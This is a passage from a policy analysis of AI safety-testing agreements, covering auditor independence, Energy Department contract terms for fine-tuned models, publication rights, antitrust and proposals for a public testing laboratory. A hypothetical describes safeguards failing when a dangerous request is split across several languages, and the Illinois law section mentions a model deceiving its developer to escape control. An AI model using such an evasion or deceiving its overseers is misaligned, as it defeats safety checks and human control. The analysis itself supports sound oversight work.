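Each company is to hire its own auditor, so it presumably chooses and pays the auditor too. None of the dated commitments requires anyone to publish the results. Listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires them to publish audited accounts, and auditors can face penalties for bad work. The accord has no comparable provisions, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

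The companies may interpret the commitment very differently. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's new access, and said it was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Another company could apparently meet the deadline by hiring a consultant to write a confidential report for its managers.

### Published and unpublished terms

The table compares what the parties have disclosed about the main arrangements.

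| Arrangement | What the evaluator or partner sees | Control over publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST consortium | What members choose to contribute | The CRADA protects trade secrets; NIST promised open work | Not stated |
| NIST's template for testing applications | A company's application | Proprietary material is restricted; the application's replies are not proprietary | Not stated |
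| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | Not published | The British government |
| METR's four-company pilot | Internal models and company information | Companies could redact their own information or leave silently, but not block the report | Donors; developers give access and tokens |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could redact or veto, and did neither | As above |
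| METR's November assessment | Extensive non-public information | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose this | As above |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Not stated | Not stated | Presumably each company |

Little is public about the NDAs behind these arrangements, but METR has explained how it protects confidential information. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Restricting information this way is easier for a small non-profit than it was for the critical-materials hub, whose 250 researchers mostly worked for other employers.

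Most of the contracts appear to be unpublished, including the American institute's 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, the British institute's agreements with developers, and METR's contracts. The accord's auditors may not have signed theirs yet. METR's summaries cover redaction and vetoes fairly well but leave other important terms unclear, such as whether an evaluator that discovers an urgent danger may warn a government without asking the developer first.

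## The Energy Department's agreements with AI developers, 2025 to 2026

The Energy Department has posted detailed sample contracts for its work with AI companies, which most parties to safety-testing agreements have not done. The contracts are part of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, which several frontier AI developers have joined. They show what the department, which also built the energy hubs, now asks for when a project involves an AI model.

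The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Slides from Idaho National Laboratory divide the work into energy, basic science and national security, with examples such as fusion power, quantum algorithms and critical materials. Safety research is at most a small part of the work. One of the mission's four working groups covers the "validation" of AI models, and the sample contracts include optional wording on building models that people can interpret and control. But this wording concerns the scientific models that the projects build, not whether a developer's own flagship models are dangerous.

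### From an executive order to $800 million in promises

President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025. The order left the terms to the department, telling it to draw up standard agreements for outside partners and to set clear policies on trade secrets and on who would own and license the results.

On 18 December the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called them "24 new research partnerships". The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) more cautiously describes the signatories as "interested in collaborating". Some signatories already had projects with the laboratories, while others had only responded to a request for information.

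A memorandum of understanding normally records what two sides hope to do, without obliging either to do it or pay for it. The announcement specifies no payments, deadlines or terms of access to any model. Anthropic said its multi-year partnership had "the potential to affect" work at all 17 national laboratories, which is not a firm commitment either. A laboratory that wanted to retrain a developer's model would still need a contract.

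The department then launched a consortium in February 2026. TechWerx, which the research institute RTI International operates for the department, runs it. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), the consortium helps members find partners and respond to calls for funding. RTI International expects the consortium's working groups to lead to joint work "under future project agreements", so joining doesn't seem to settle who will own the results. Scale AI, which had already signed a memorandum, said membership gave it a formal seat in the working groups.

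In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced that consortium members had committed more than $800 million, including computing time and credits, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding. The department did not publish a breakdown, so it is unclear how much was cash. A credit for using a model probably costs the developer less than its listed price, so the total probably overstates what the members are giving up.

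An undated list on the Department of Energy's website names 66 partner organisations. Three of them, the Electric Power Research Institute, the Tennessee Valley Authority and Applied Materials, were also partners in the earlier hubs. The list includes all 24 original signatories except Anthropic. The page gives no reason for the omission, and the omission alone does not show that the partnership has ended.

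### How the sample contracts fit together

The Department of Energy published its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) on 31 March and posted a revised set on 2 July. The samples are for teams that win funding through the mission's call for applications. The terms are negotiable, and a developer that deals with a laboratory outside the call may get quite different ones.

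A team signs contracts at two levels. The lead organisation signs a funding agreement with the department. This is called an "other transaction" because it is not a grant, loan or purchase contract, so many of the usual rules do not apply. Each funding agreement includes one of two patent appendices and one of two data appendices, "open" or "proprietary". The team's members then sign project agreements with one another. For work with a national laboratory, the department prefers a short "Bridge Agreement", which relies on the same law as a CRADA. Projects that are not fully open also have a data use agreement, which contains most of the terms on AI models.

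Neither the laboratory nor the company pays the other under the Bridge Agreement, and either can leave with 30 days' notice. The company could therefore withdraw its model halfway through a project.

The invention terms are mostly familiar. The company can keep title to its own inventions, subject to the government's free licence, the march-in right and the manufacturing condition. It also gets an option to negotiate an exclusive licence to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field. Under the simpler patent appendix, the government's licence also covers developing and distributing AI models for science, and use in the American Science Cloud, through which the department plans to give scientists access to data and models.

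The data use agreement covers much more than inventions. It applies to every "AI artifact", a term that includes datasets, code, prompts, outputs and model weights (the numbers a model learns during training). The agreement divides these into background and project artifacts, which correspond to background and foreground IP. Each party owns the project artifacts it develops alone, and the parties share ownership of those they develop together.

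### Fine-tuning a developer's model on laboratory data

Suppose Argonne has years of records from electrolyte experiments, and a frontier AI developer has a general model that is good at chemistry. They decide to fine-tune the model (train it further) on Argonne's records to predict which new electrolytes will work.

The developer still owns its original model, and Argonne keeps whatever rights it had in the records. Each gives the other a free but revocable licence to use the model or the records for the project only. The developer therefore can't use the records to train its next general model, and Argonne can't use the original model for unrelated research. Both licences end with the project unless the two sides sign a separate agreement.

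The fine-tuned model is harder because it combines the developer's work with what it learned from Argonne's records. The Department of Energy offers three ownership options:

| Option | Who owns the fine-tuned weights | What Argonne and the developer would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A | The party that developed them | Who "developed" them if Argonne supplies the data and the company does the training |
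| B | Both parties | Whether either can license them without the other's consent |
| C | The company, while the laboratory owns the architecture and training code | What the laboratory owns if the company had already designed the architecture |

Option A protects the developer even if Argonne's staff do all the training. Argonne would own the new weights, but any use of them would still depend on the licence for the original model. Joint ownership has the same limitation. Option C makes more sense for a model the laboratory designed itself, because a frontier developer is unlikely to give up its architecture.

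The two sides must also choose who may deploy the finished model. If they choose the developer, it may distribute the model for use in the United States. Argonne and the department keep a permanent licence to use, modify and distribute it, but for two years they may share non-public material outside the government only with contractors who sign an NDA. If they choose Argonne and the department, the developer may use the model but share it only with its own support contractors.

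Either way, Argonne has a permanent right to use the fine-tuned model. But its right to use the original model ends with the project, and the fine-tuned weights may be largely the original ones with small changes. The sample has no rule for which term prevails. Argonne would need to settle this before training starts, ideally with a licence to keep using whatever remains of the original model in the fine-tuned one. An optional attachment lists who owns each artifact and what restrictions apply, much like the reactor hub's list of background IP.

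Possessing the weights may matter more than owning them. If the developer trains and runs the model on its own servers, Argonne could own the weights but never receive them, and could depend on the developer to keep the model available.

The model's predictions are also project artifacts, so they belong to whoever "develops" them. The sample is unclear about who that is when an Argonne chemist writes the prompt and the developer's model produces the answer. Argonne seems to have the better claim because its chemist did the work, but it would be safer to state this in the contract. If the chemist then invents a new electrolyte with the model's help, Argonne's usual patent terms apply. The developer's option might cover that invention, which would let the developer seek an exclusive licence to the electrolyte.

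### Confidential information and government use

The proprietary data appendix separates a company's existing secrets from the results of the project. The company can mark trade secrets it developed at its own expense with a "limited rights" notice, which has no expiry date. The government may use this material internally but needs written permission to disclose it to most outsiders. It can share the material with support contractors, and with national laboratories and non-profit research institutions "for evaluation purposes", if they keep it confidential. The evaluation exception might let a non-profit outside evaluator see a developer's information, although it may be meant only for reviews of the funded project.

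Under the sample data use agreement, the company can mark the project's results as protected data for five years, the usual maximum for a CRADA. A July clause in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), under which a contractor runs the department's particle-physics laboratory, also allows up to five years unless the department authorises a different period. Once the protection ends, the government may use and publish the data however it likes. It may do the same immediately with anything the company delivers unmarked. If the department thinks a marking is unjustified, it must give the company at least 30 days to correct the marking before removing it.

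A company cannot protect the summary report, research data that appears in publications, or general results showing "technical breakthroughs, milestones or achievements" or progress towards the department's targets. The list does not clearly cover tests that a model failed, so a company could have to release its good results but be allowed to keep some of the bad ones confidential for five years.

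A frontier developer has good reasons not to hand over the weights under these terms. If it delivers the fine-tuned model with a five-year marking, the government might be free to publish the weights after that period, including much of the original model. The limited-rights notice may not help, because it excludes computer software and the appendix provides no separate notice for software. The developer would have to negotiate a better clause or establish that weights are data rather than software. The original model might have little commercial value after five years, but releasing it could still be dangerous. However, the data use agreement lets the parties restrict the release of high-risk models.

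The department wants other scientists to use the work it funds. The standard milestone for building a model requires the team to provide the model through the American Science Cloud. The team must also certify that it has sufficient rights to every component, including any pre-trained model. A team that plans to fine-tune a frontier model therefore needs the developer's permission for other scientists to use the result.

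Restrictions on foreign access could also hinder safety testing. For two years after the funding agreement ends, a company needs the department's written approval to share non-public data with an organisation under foreign control. The UK AI Security Institute apparently could not test an unreleased fine-tuned model without this approval. For organisations under the control of China, Russia and certain other countries, the restriction has no end date. Neither restriction applies to results released under an open-source licence.

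### What the partners may publish

Under the Bridge Agreement, a laboratory or company that wants to publish must give the other side 30 days to object in writing. It must consider any objections but does not have to accept them. This gives researchers more freedom than the carmakers' battery consortium does.

The data use agreement is vaguer. It requires the partners to coordinate publications to avoid revealing protected, private or export-controlled information. They may publish the results of benchmarks (standard tests of a model's performance) "after review by both Parties". The sample sets no deadline for this review and no procedure for resolving disagreements. If Argonne found that the developer's model performed badly, it could point to the 30-day rule in the Bridge Agreement, but the developer might argue that the benchmark rule took priority. It would be better to put the same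 deadline in both contracts.

The agreement also requires the partners to carry out a safety assessment and red-team testing before releasing a model that could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. In red-team testing, testers deliberately try to make a model cause harm. The partners must also keep records of training and testing that are detailed enough to support safety audits. These records could be valuable to an outside evaluator, but the agreement gives outsiders no clear right to see them.

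The funding agreement is more helpful to employees who want to report a problem. A company may not use NDAs to stop its staff from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. The NDAs it uses for the project must also preserve existing legal rights to report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". This clause creates no new rights, so an outside evaluator such as METR would still need its own right to warn a government.

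### What changed between March and July

The most important addition in July was a second Bridge Agreement, for open projects. The partners exchange nothing proprietary and agree to release their results, including any model's code, weights and architecture, under an open-source licence. These terms avoid most of the arguments over fine-tuned models. They suit developers that already publish their weights, but a company that sells access to a secret model could hardly accept them. The open data appendix also gained a clause that encourages researchers to publish, although they need the department's approval for press releases.

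The revised funding agreement is easier on companies in one respect. In March, a company had to guarantee that the data it used infringed nobody's rights, which would have been hard for a developer that had trained its model on text from much of the internet. In July, the department limited the guarantee to the best of the company's knowledge after reasonable checks. But the data use agreement still contains an unqualified promise, which a developer would also need to change.

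The department also widened the company's duty to cover the government's legal costs and damages. The March wording covered claims for death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. The July version covers claims "of any character resulting from the project", with an exception for the government's own fault. If a copyright owner sued the government over a model, the developer might have to pay even if it had met the weaker guarantee.

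The Department of Energy also cut the time teams have to negotiate and sign their project agreements from 90 days to 30. Lawyers for the critical-materials hub took far longer over a plan that did not have to deal with AI models. The three ownership options for fine-tuned models did not change, so a team that wants to use one will have to choose among them and fill the gaps within a month.

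## Which energy-centre terms suit public AI safety research

The Energy Department's sample contracts are written for projects that both the laboratory and the company want to succeed, but a safety researcher may be looking for evidence that the company should delay its next model. None of the energy centres existed to find dangers in its partners' products, so the case for borrowing their terms rests mostly on inference from how companies behaved there. Published proposals for AI focus on who must grant access and who may block a release, with much less on ownership or on what partners may tell each other.

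### Where the comparison breaks down

The critical-materials hub could carry on without a company that rejected one of its clauses, but this would be much harder for a public AI safety laboratory. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers. If one refused to sign, the laboratory might be unable to test the model that most needed testing.

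The energy centres also had inventions that companies wanted. In AI safety, the developer controls the scarce resource, access to the model, and has little use for a university's patents. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that private companies control much of the data and computing power that an outside audit requires. A public laboratory could offer early warning of flaws, and perhaps expertise on weapons that a developer lacks. These would be useful to a developer but not essential.

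A bad result could also stop the developer from launching a model, and some results are dangerous to publish. A method for getting a model to help build a weapon, for example, stays dangerous at least until every affected developer has fixed the fault. A developer can cite that danger honestly or to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which.

The reactor hub took about a year to settle its IP plan, which may be too slow for AI safety research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. A developer could replace a model before the lawyers had agreed on how to test it. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reported that Anthropic now waits 14 days after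 training a model before letting it do research on improving later ones. An evaluator would have only that long to influence the decision.

### Contracts, tools and background IP

**Agreements signed before work starts** suit AI safety research well. Before anyone has tested a model, neither side knows whether the findings will be embarrassing, so a developer may accept a publication rule that it would oppose later. This mattered less in energy research. A public funder could require universities to sign before they receive a grant, as the battery hub did. For developers, Total's general agreements with the bioenergy institute are a better precedent. A laboratory could use similar agreements and add a page for each new model.

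**Pooling tools without exclusive rights** is probably the easiest term to transfer. Running a safety test does not require building a factory, so the usual argument for exclusive licences, that they protect such investments, does not apply. An exclusive licence would also stop other developers from using the test. A laboratory could pool its testing software and grading methods under an open licence, much as the reactor hub licensed its software non-exclusively to competitors, but it would still have to keep some test questions secret.

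**A single contracting office** would save work by reducing the number of contracts. Twenty universities that each signed with five developers would need 100 contracts, but only 25 if each university and developer signed once with the office. The office could also insist on the same publication terms for everyone, so that a developer couldn't favour whichever university accepted the weakest terms.

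The drawback is that all 20 universities would be cut off if one relationship broke down. Britain's institute lost early access to some models after a single request from the White House. The carbon-capture project's five-year fallback would be far too slow here. The plan could instead let a university negotiate for itself if the office had not reached a deal within a month.

**Declared background IP** also suits AI safety research, where it would cover tests instead of the older code it covered at the reactor hub. Before seeing anything confidential, a safety researcher would list the tests she already had. Otherwise the developer could later argue that her test depended on its secrets. The developer would identify what it considered confidential before showing it to her. The list would narrow such disputes but not end them, because it cannot cover ideas she has not had yet.

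### Meetings, advice and money

Meeting with competitors separately helped the critical-materials hub. This practice also suits AI developers, and competition law gives them another reason to prefer it. The laboratory's own staff could combine what they learned from each company and publish the general lessons, as METR did after its four-company pilot.

Advisory seats without votes are a reasonable way to get companies' technical advice, but they limit companies' influence less than they seem to. The reactor hub's Industry Council undervalued the hub's accident research, and AI developers would have a stronger motive to steer a laboratory away from work that threatened their products. If the laboratory published its council's minutes, as the reactor hub did, outsiders could see whether it had followed such advice, but this would not help much if a developer without a vote could still withdraw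 its model.

Company funding is the term I would be most reluctant to copy.

Companies in the energy centres showed that they were serious by paying 20 percent of their costs. But a company that makes the same payment towards safety research, or provides free computing time, can withdraw that support when it dislikes a result.

Illinois has tried to limit this problem in its new audit law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer may pay its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. But the developer still decides whom to hire next year. Another clause may be a better model for a public laboratory. It makes every large developer pay a share of the state's costs of administering the law. The clause covers only those costs, but a similar compulsory fee could also fund research, and no company could cancel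 it after a bad report.

### Deadlines for publication

BP's contract at Berkeley set a fixed time limit on the company's review, which is worth copying with an exception for dangerous details. Illinois already has a deadline for audits. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and why.

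The developer makes the redactions itself, however, and may do so to protect trade secrets as well as public safety. A laboratory's contract could let the developer mark its own trade secrets but have a small panel from outside the company decide which details are too dangerous to publish. If the developer missed the deadline, the researcher could publish everything the panel had cleared.

A deadline can also work against the evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised an OpenAI proposal for mandatory government testing before release. Under the proposal, the government's testing centre could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the centre missed the deadline. The test would therefore have little effect unless the centre had enough staff to keep up with every new model. A public laboratory should accept deadlines only if missing one does not automatically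 clear the model for release.

### One flaw and three developers

Suppose a university researcher has confidential access to an unreleased model from developer A. She finds that its safeguards fail when a user splits a dangerous request across several languages, and she writes a test that reveals the fault. Developers B and C probably train their models in a similar way, so she suspects their models have the same fault.

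Her options depend on the contract. A pooled arrangement would resemble the battery hub's, with one NDA and one plan for all members, including the three developers. Under a one-to-one contract, she or her university would have an agreement with A alone. A control plan would follow the reactor hub's practice of labelling each part of a report by who may see it. The table applies these three models to her case, though existing AI agreements may not have these exact terms.

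| | Pooled | One-to-one | Control plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may she tell? | All members, including B and C | Only A, unless A agrees | B and C learn of the general fault; A's details stay restricted |
| Who owns the test? | Her university, with free use for members | Probably her university, but A may claim that it contains confidential information | Her university, with a record of anything that came from A |
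| When can she publish? | After the members' review | After A's review, which may have no deadline | The general finding on a fixed date; the working prompts later, if at all |

The pooled arrangement is the fastest way to warn B and C, but it could also give A's competitors a working attack on A's model before A has fixed it. A would expect this and would probably give the researcher less access from the start.

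Under the one-to-one contract, A can fix its own model quietly and has no commercial reason to help its rivals. If the researcher's test contains nothing confidential, she could still run it on the public versions of B's and C's models and report the results without mentioning A. But A might object that she got the idea from its unreleased model. A dated list of her earlier tests would help her answer that objection if it included a similar test.

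The control plan looks best for this case. B and C need to know that splitting requests across languages can defeat a model's safeguards, and they need a test they can run themselves. They don't need to know how A's safeguards work or when A plans to release the model. The laboratory should decide where the general finding ends and A's secrets begin, after hearing A's objections. If A decided, the plan could become as restrictive as the one-to-one contract.

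The plan also needs deadlines. BP's limit of 90 days would be a long time to leave B and C unaware of a fault like this. The laboratory could warn them within days, give all three developers a few weeks to fix their models, and then publish the general finding.

Illinois law would not help the researcher much. It lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident", but this generally means that harm has already occurred or that a model has deceived its developer to escape control outside a test designed to provoke this. A fault she found in a test would not normally count. The law also stops developers from using contracts to silence their own safety staff, but not outside researchers. Her contract would therefore need to give her the right to warn a government.

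### What competition law allows

Telling three developers about the same fault is very different from arranging for all three to postpone their models. Public debate about antitrust, the American law against agreements that restrain competition, has mostly been about coordinated delays of this kind.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for competing developers to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace. Within days, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The following week, a lawsuit accused four developers of coordinating a slowdown that could harm their paying subscribers, according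 to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed the industry's request for an exemption as a ruse. The Trump administration seems to share this suspicion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. "Moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted to protect their lead from newcomers.

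Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too, though many would like the agencies to explain what is allowed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them whether competitors could agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation, but guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that kept competitors out. Another cited a Supreme Court decision on professional engineers in doubting that courts could weigh safety benefits against lost competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors and did not attribute answers by name, so the answers show a range of arguments but cannot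 be treated as a survey of the profession.

Sharing safety research should be easier to defend than the slowdown the Chamber asked about. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

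The researcher's laboratory could reduce the risk further by sharing details of the fault and the test, but no prices, customer information or release dates. Each developer would then decide separately what to do. If all three delayed their models because the fault was serious, that would look much less like a conspiracy than a delay agreed at a meeting. The laboratory could ask for a business review letter before it started, because waiting for one after finding a dangerous fault would delay the warning.

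### The case for voluntary partnership

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments, most visibly in its accord with six companies. The best argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows how to test these models well. Voluntary arrangements can change as people learn, but a poor method written into law may last for years. METR went from reviewing Anthropic's documents to having employee-like access in about a year, faster than most legislatures could have acted.

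Three technology industry groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, made a related argument against the Illinois law. They said there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards for its audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replied that the audits don't begin until 2028, that a legal requirement would encourage people to develop the missing methods, and that the audit itself is modest. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill.

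*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives another reason to value voluntary action, which is that competition can spread good practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an executive with an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry that competes hard for staff.

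Amodei does not think voluntary partnership is enough, and argues for legislation in the same essay because one company's defection could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved safely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more sceptical of the companies. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Voluntary partnership is a good way to find out which terms work, but a poor way to reach the developer least willing to accept a visit.

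### The case for access required by law

Amodei's November proposals would require access by law. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. Evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access". The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. The other two principles would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement and moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

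A law would appeal to researchers because developers could no longer end access over findings they disliked. It could rule out the silent withdrawals that METR's pilot allowed while still letting evaluators choose their methods. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an advocacy group, similarly combines binding federal standards with outside assurance and public disclosure. It would give developers four business days to report material changes in how people oversee automated AI research.

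Congress may not pass anything like this soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto whatever they passed and that a veto-proof bipartisan majority was unlikely.

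Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped in later negotiations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Illinois requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. A developer that fails to hire an auditor can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

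The law has considerable limits. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. The law does not clearly entitle the auditor to experiment on an unreleased model. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. An Illinois auditor could therefore see less than METR has seen by agreement. A developer that trains its models more efficiently might also fall below the computing threshold and not be covered.

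A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would add some supervision of auditors. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the government would license independent verification organisations, and large developers would hire them. Licensing would exclude unqualified auditors, but the developer would presumably still choose which licensed auditor to hire.

The European Union has gone further on access to models. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate serious risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that the draft procedural rules also covered model weights and the computers that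 host them.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's first formal step, on 24 August, was to send developers requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

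These powers belong to the Commission, so a university researcher would get access to a model through them only if the Commission appointed her as an expert. She would then be working on the Commission's investigation rather than choosing her own questions, and would probably need its permission to publish.

### Working without the developers

Cohen also told Stanton that there should be "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Tech Policy Press published a similar warning that enforcement would be weak if the only people able to audit AI systems worked for the regulated companies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the most direct way to build that expertise, though neither source proposed relying solely on them.

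The case for open models is strong. The researcher who found the language fault could study one without an NDA, examine its internal workings, change its training and publish without a company's review. Other scientists could repeat the experiment on exactly the same model, which they can't do when the evidence is in a redacted report. No developer or government could end the project by withdrawing her access. The combustion facility's open research had some of the same advantages.

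Researchers cannot answer every safety question with open models, though. A fault in an open model may not exist in a more capable closed one, and a safeguard that works on one may fail on the other. Researchers also cannot learn from open weights how a company monitors the models it uses internally. Large experiments still need a lot of computing power. Even research on open models needs some publication rules, because a method that defeats one model's safeguards could work on many others, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

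It makes sense to develop and check tests on open models first, then use the scarce confidential access for questions that require a developer's own model. This would also help with ownership, because a researcher who had already published her test could much more easily show that it was hers.

### Proposals for a public laboratory

Several proposals include parts of a hub-like laboratory. The closest is a 2025 federal bill that would have given the Energy Department a central role. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, the department could arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new threshold, subject to Congress's approval, so the threshold would be easier to correct than the fixed number in Illinois.

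Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University as saying that testing before release was important "but it is not enough". Ho wanted lawmakers to add a system for reporting harm after release. A laboratory that received those reports could check other developers' models for the same fault, which no single company is well placed to do.

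The Institute for Security and Technology argues for public testing because government assessors, with only about five developers to cover, could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* favours a more dispersed system, in which each developer engages at least one qualified evaluator, and governments and industry make sure that evaluators have money and access. The two approaches could work together if a public laboratory maintained the shared tests and private evaluators used them inside the companies.

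Public AI safety researchers need computing power from a source that AI developers don't control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), an earlier bill with the same title as the audit law, would have created a consortium to develop ILCompute, a public cloud service. The law that the governor signed in July does not include this plan.

None of these proposals includes a full membership agreement like the energy hubs'. An AI safety laboratory could copy the hubs' single contracting office and shared tools, but it would need public money and a publication rule that no developer could veto. The reactor and critical-materials hubs each received about $25 million a year, two and a half times the current budget of the US government's AI testing centre. A laboratory on that scale would be affordable, though it would have to compete with AI developers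 for staff.

The Energy Department could offer secure buildings and staff used to handling secrets. But it also wants the developers' help with its Genesis Mission, and it may be reluctant to publish a damaging report on a company's model if its science programme depends on that model. If Congress put the laboratory in the department, Congress could require the director to send it findings directly and could fund the work separately from Genesis.
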